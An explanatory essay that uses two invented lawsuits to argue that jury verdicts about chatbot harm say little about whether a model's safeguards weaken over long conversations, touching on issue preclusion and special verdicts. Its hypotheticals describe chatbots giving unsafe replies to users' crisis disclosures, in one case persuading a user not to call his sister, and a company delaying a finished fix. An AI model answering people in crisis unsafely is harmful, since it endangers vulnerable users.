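Suppose the parents of an invented user, Daniel, sue the maker of his chatbot. Experts for both sides replay his log and agree that the chatbot gives unsafe replies to 8% of his crisis disclosures, whether he has sent five messages or 900. An internal memo shows that the company knew of the problem and delayed a finished fix to meet a launch date. Daniel's last messages show that one unsafe reply persuaded him not to call his sister. The jury finds the design defective and awards his parents $5 million, even though both sides agreed that the chatbot was no more likely to fail late in a conversation than early in one.

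Now suppose the family of another invented user, Priya, sues a different company. In her log, unsafe replies rise from 2% early in the thread to 12% after 800 messages, and a replay with the same disclosures confirms that the history caused the rise. But Priya had stopped using the chatbot five weeks before she died, and in those weeks she lost her job and stopped taking her medication. The jury accepts that the long history made unsafe replies six times as common, but it isn't persuaded that those replies were a substantial factor in her death, so the company wins.

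A newspaper might report that a jury had found Daniel's chatbot dangerous and cleared Priya's. A reader who relied on those headlines to judge whether safeguards fail in long conversations would be wrong about both cases.

The verdicts wouldn't settle the question for later courts either. A company that has lost on an issue sometimes can't contest it again in another suit, but only if the earlier judgment depended on that issue. Both companies could argue the point again, because the judgment for Daniel's parents didn't depend on conversation length, and the company won Priya's case despite the finding that length had an effect.

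If a lawsuit alleges a failure to warn that a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, the judge could get a clearer answer by asking jurors to state in writing whether that weakening occurred. In California, nine of the twelve jurors would have to agree. Even then, they would have found only that the effect more likely than not occurred in one version of one model. The replay results behind their finding would be more useful to researchers than the verdict, if the court did not seal them.
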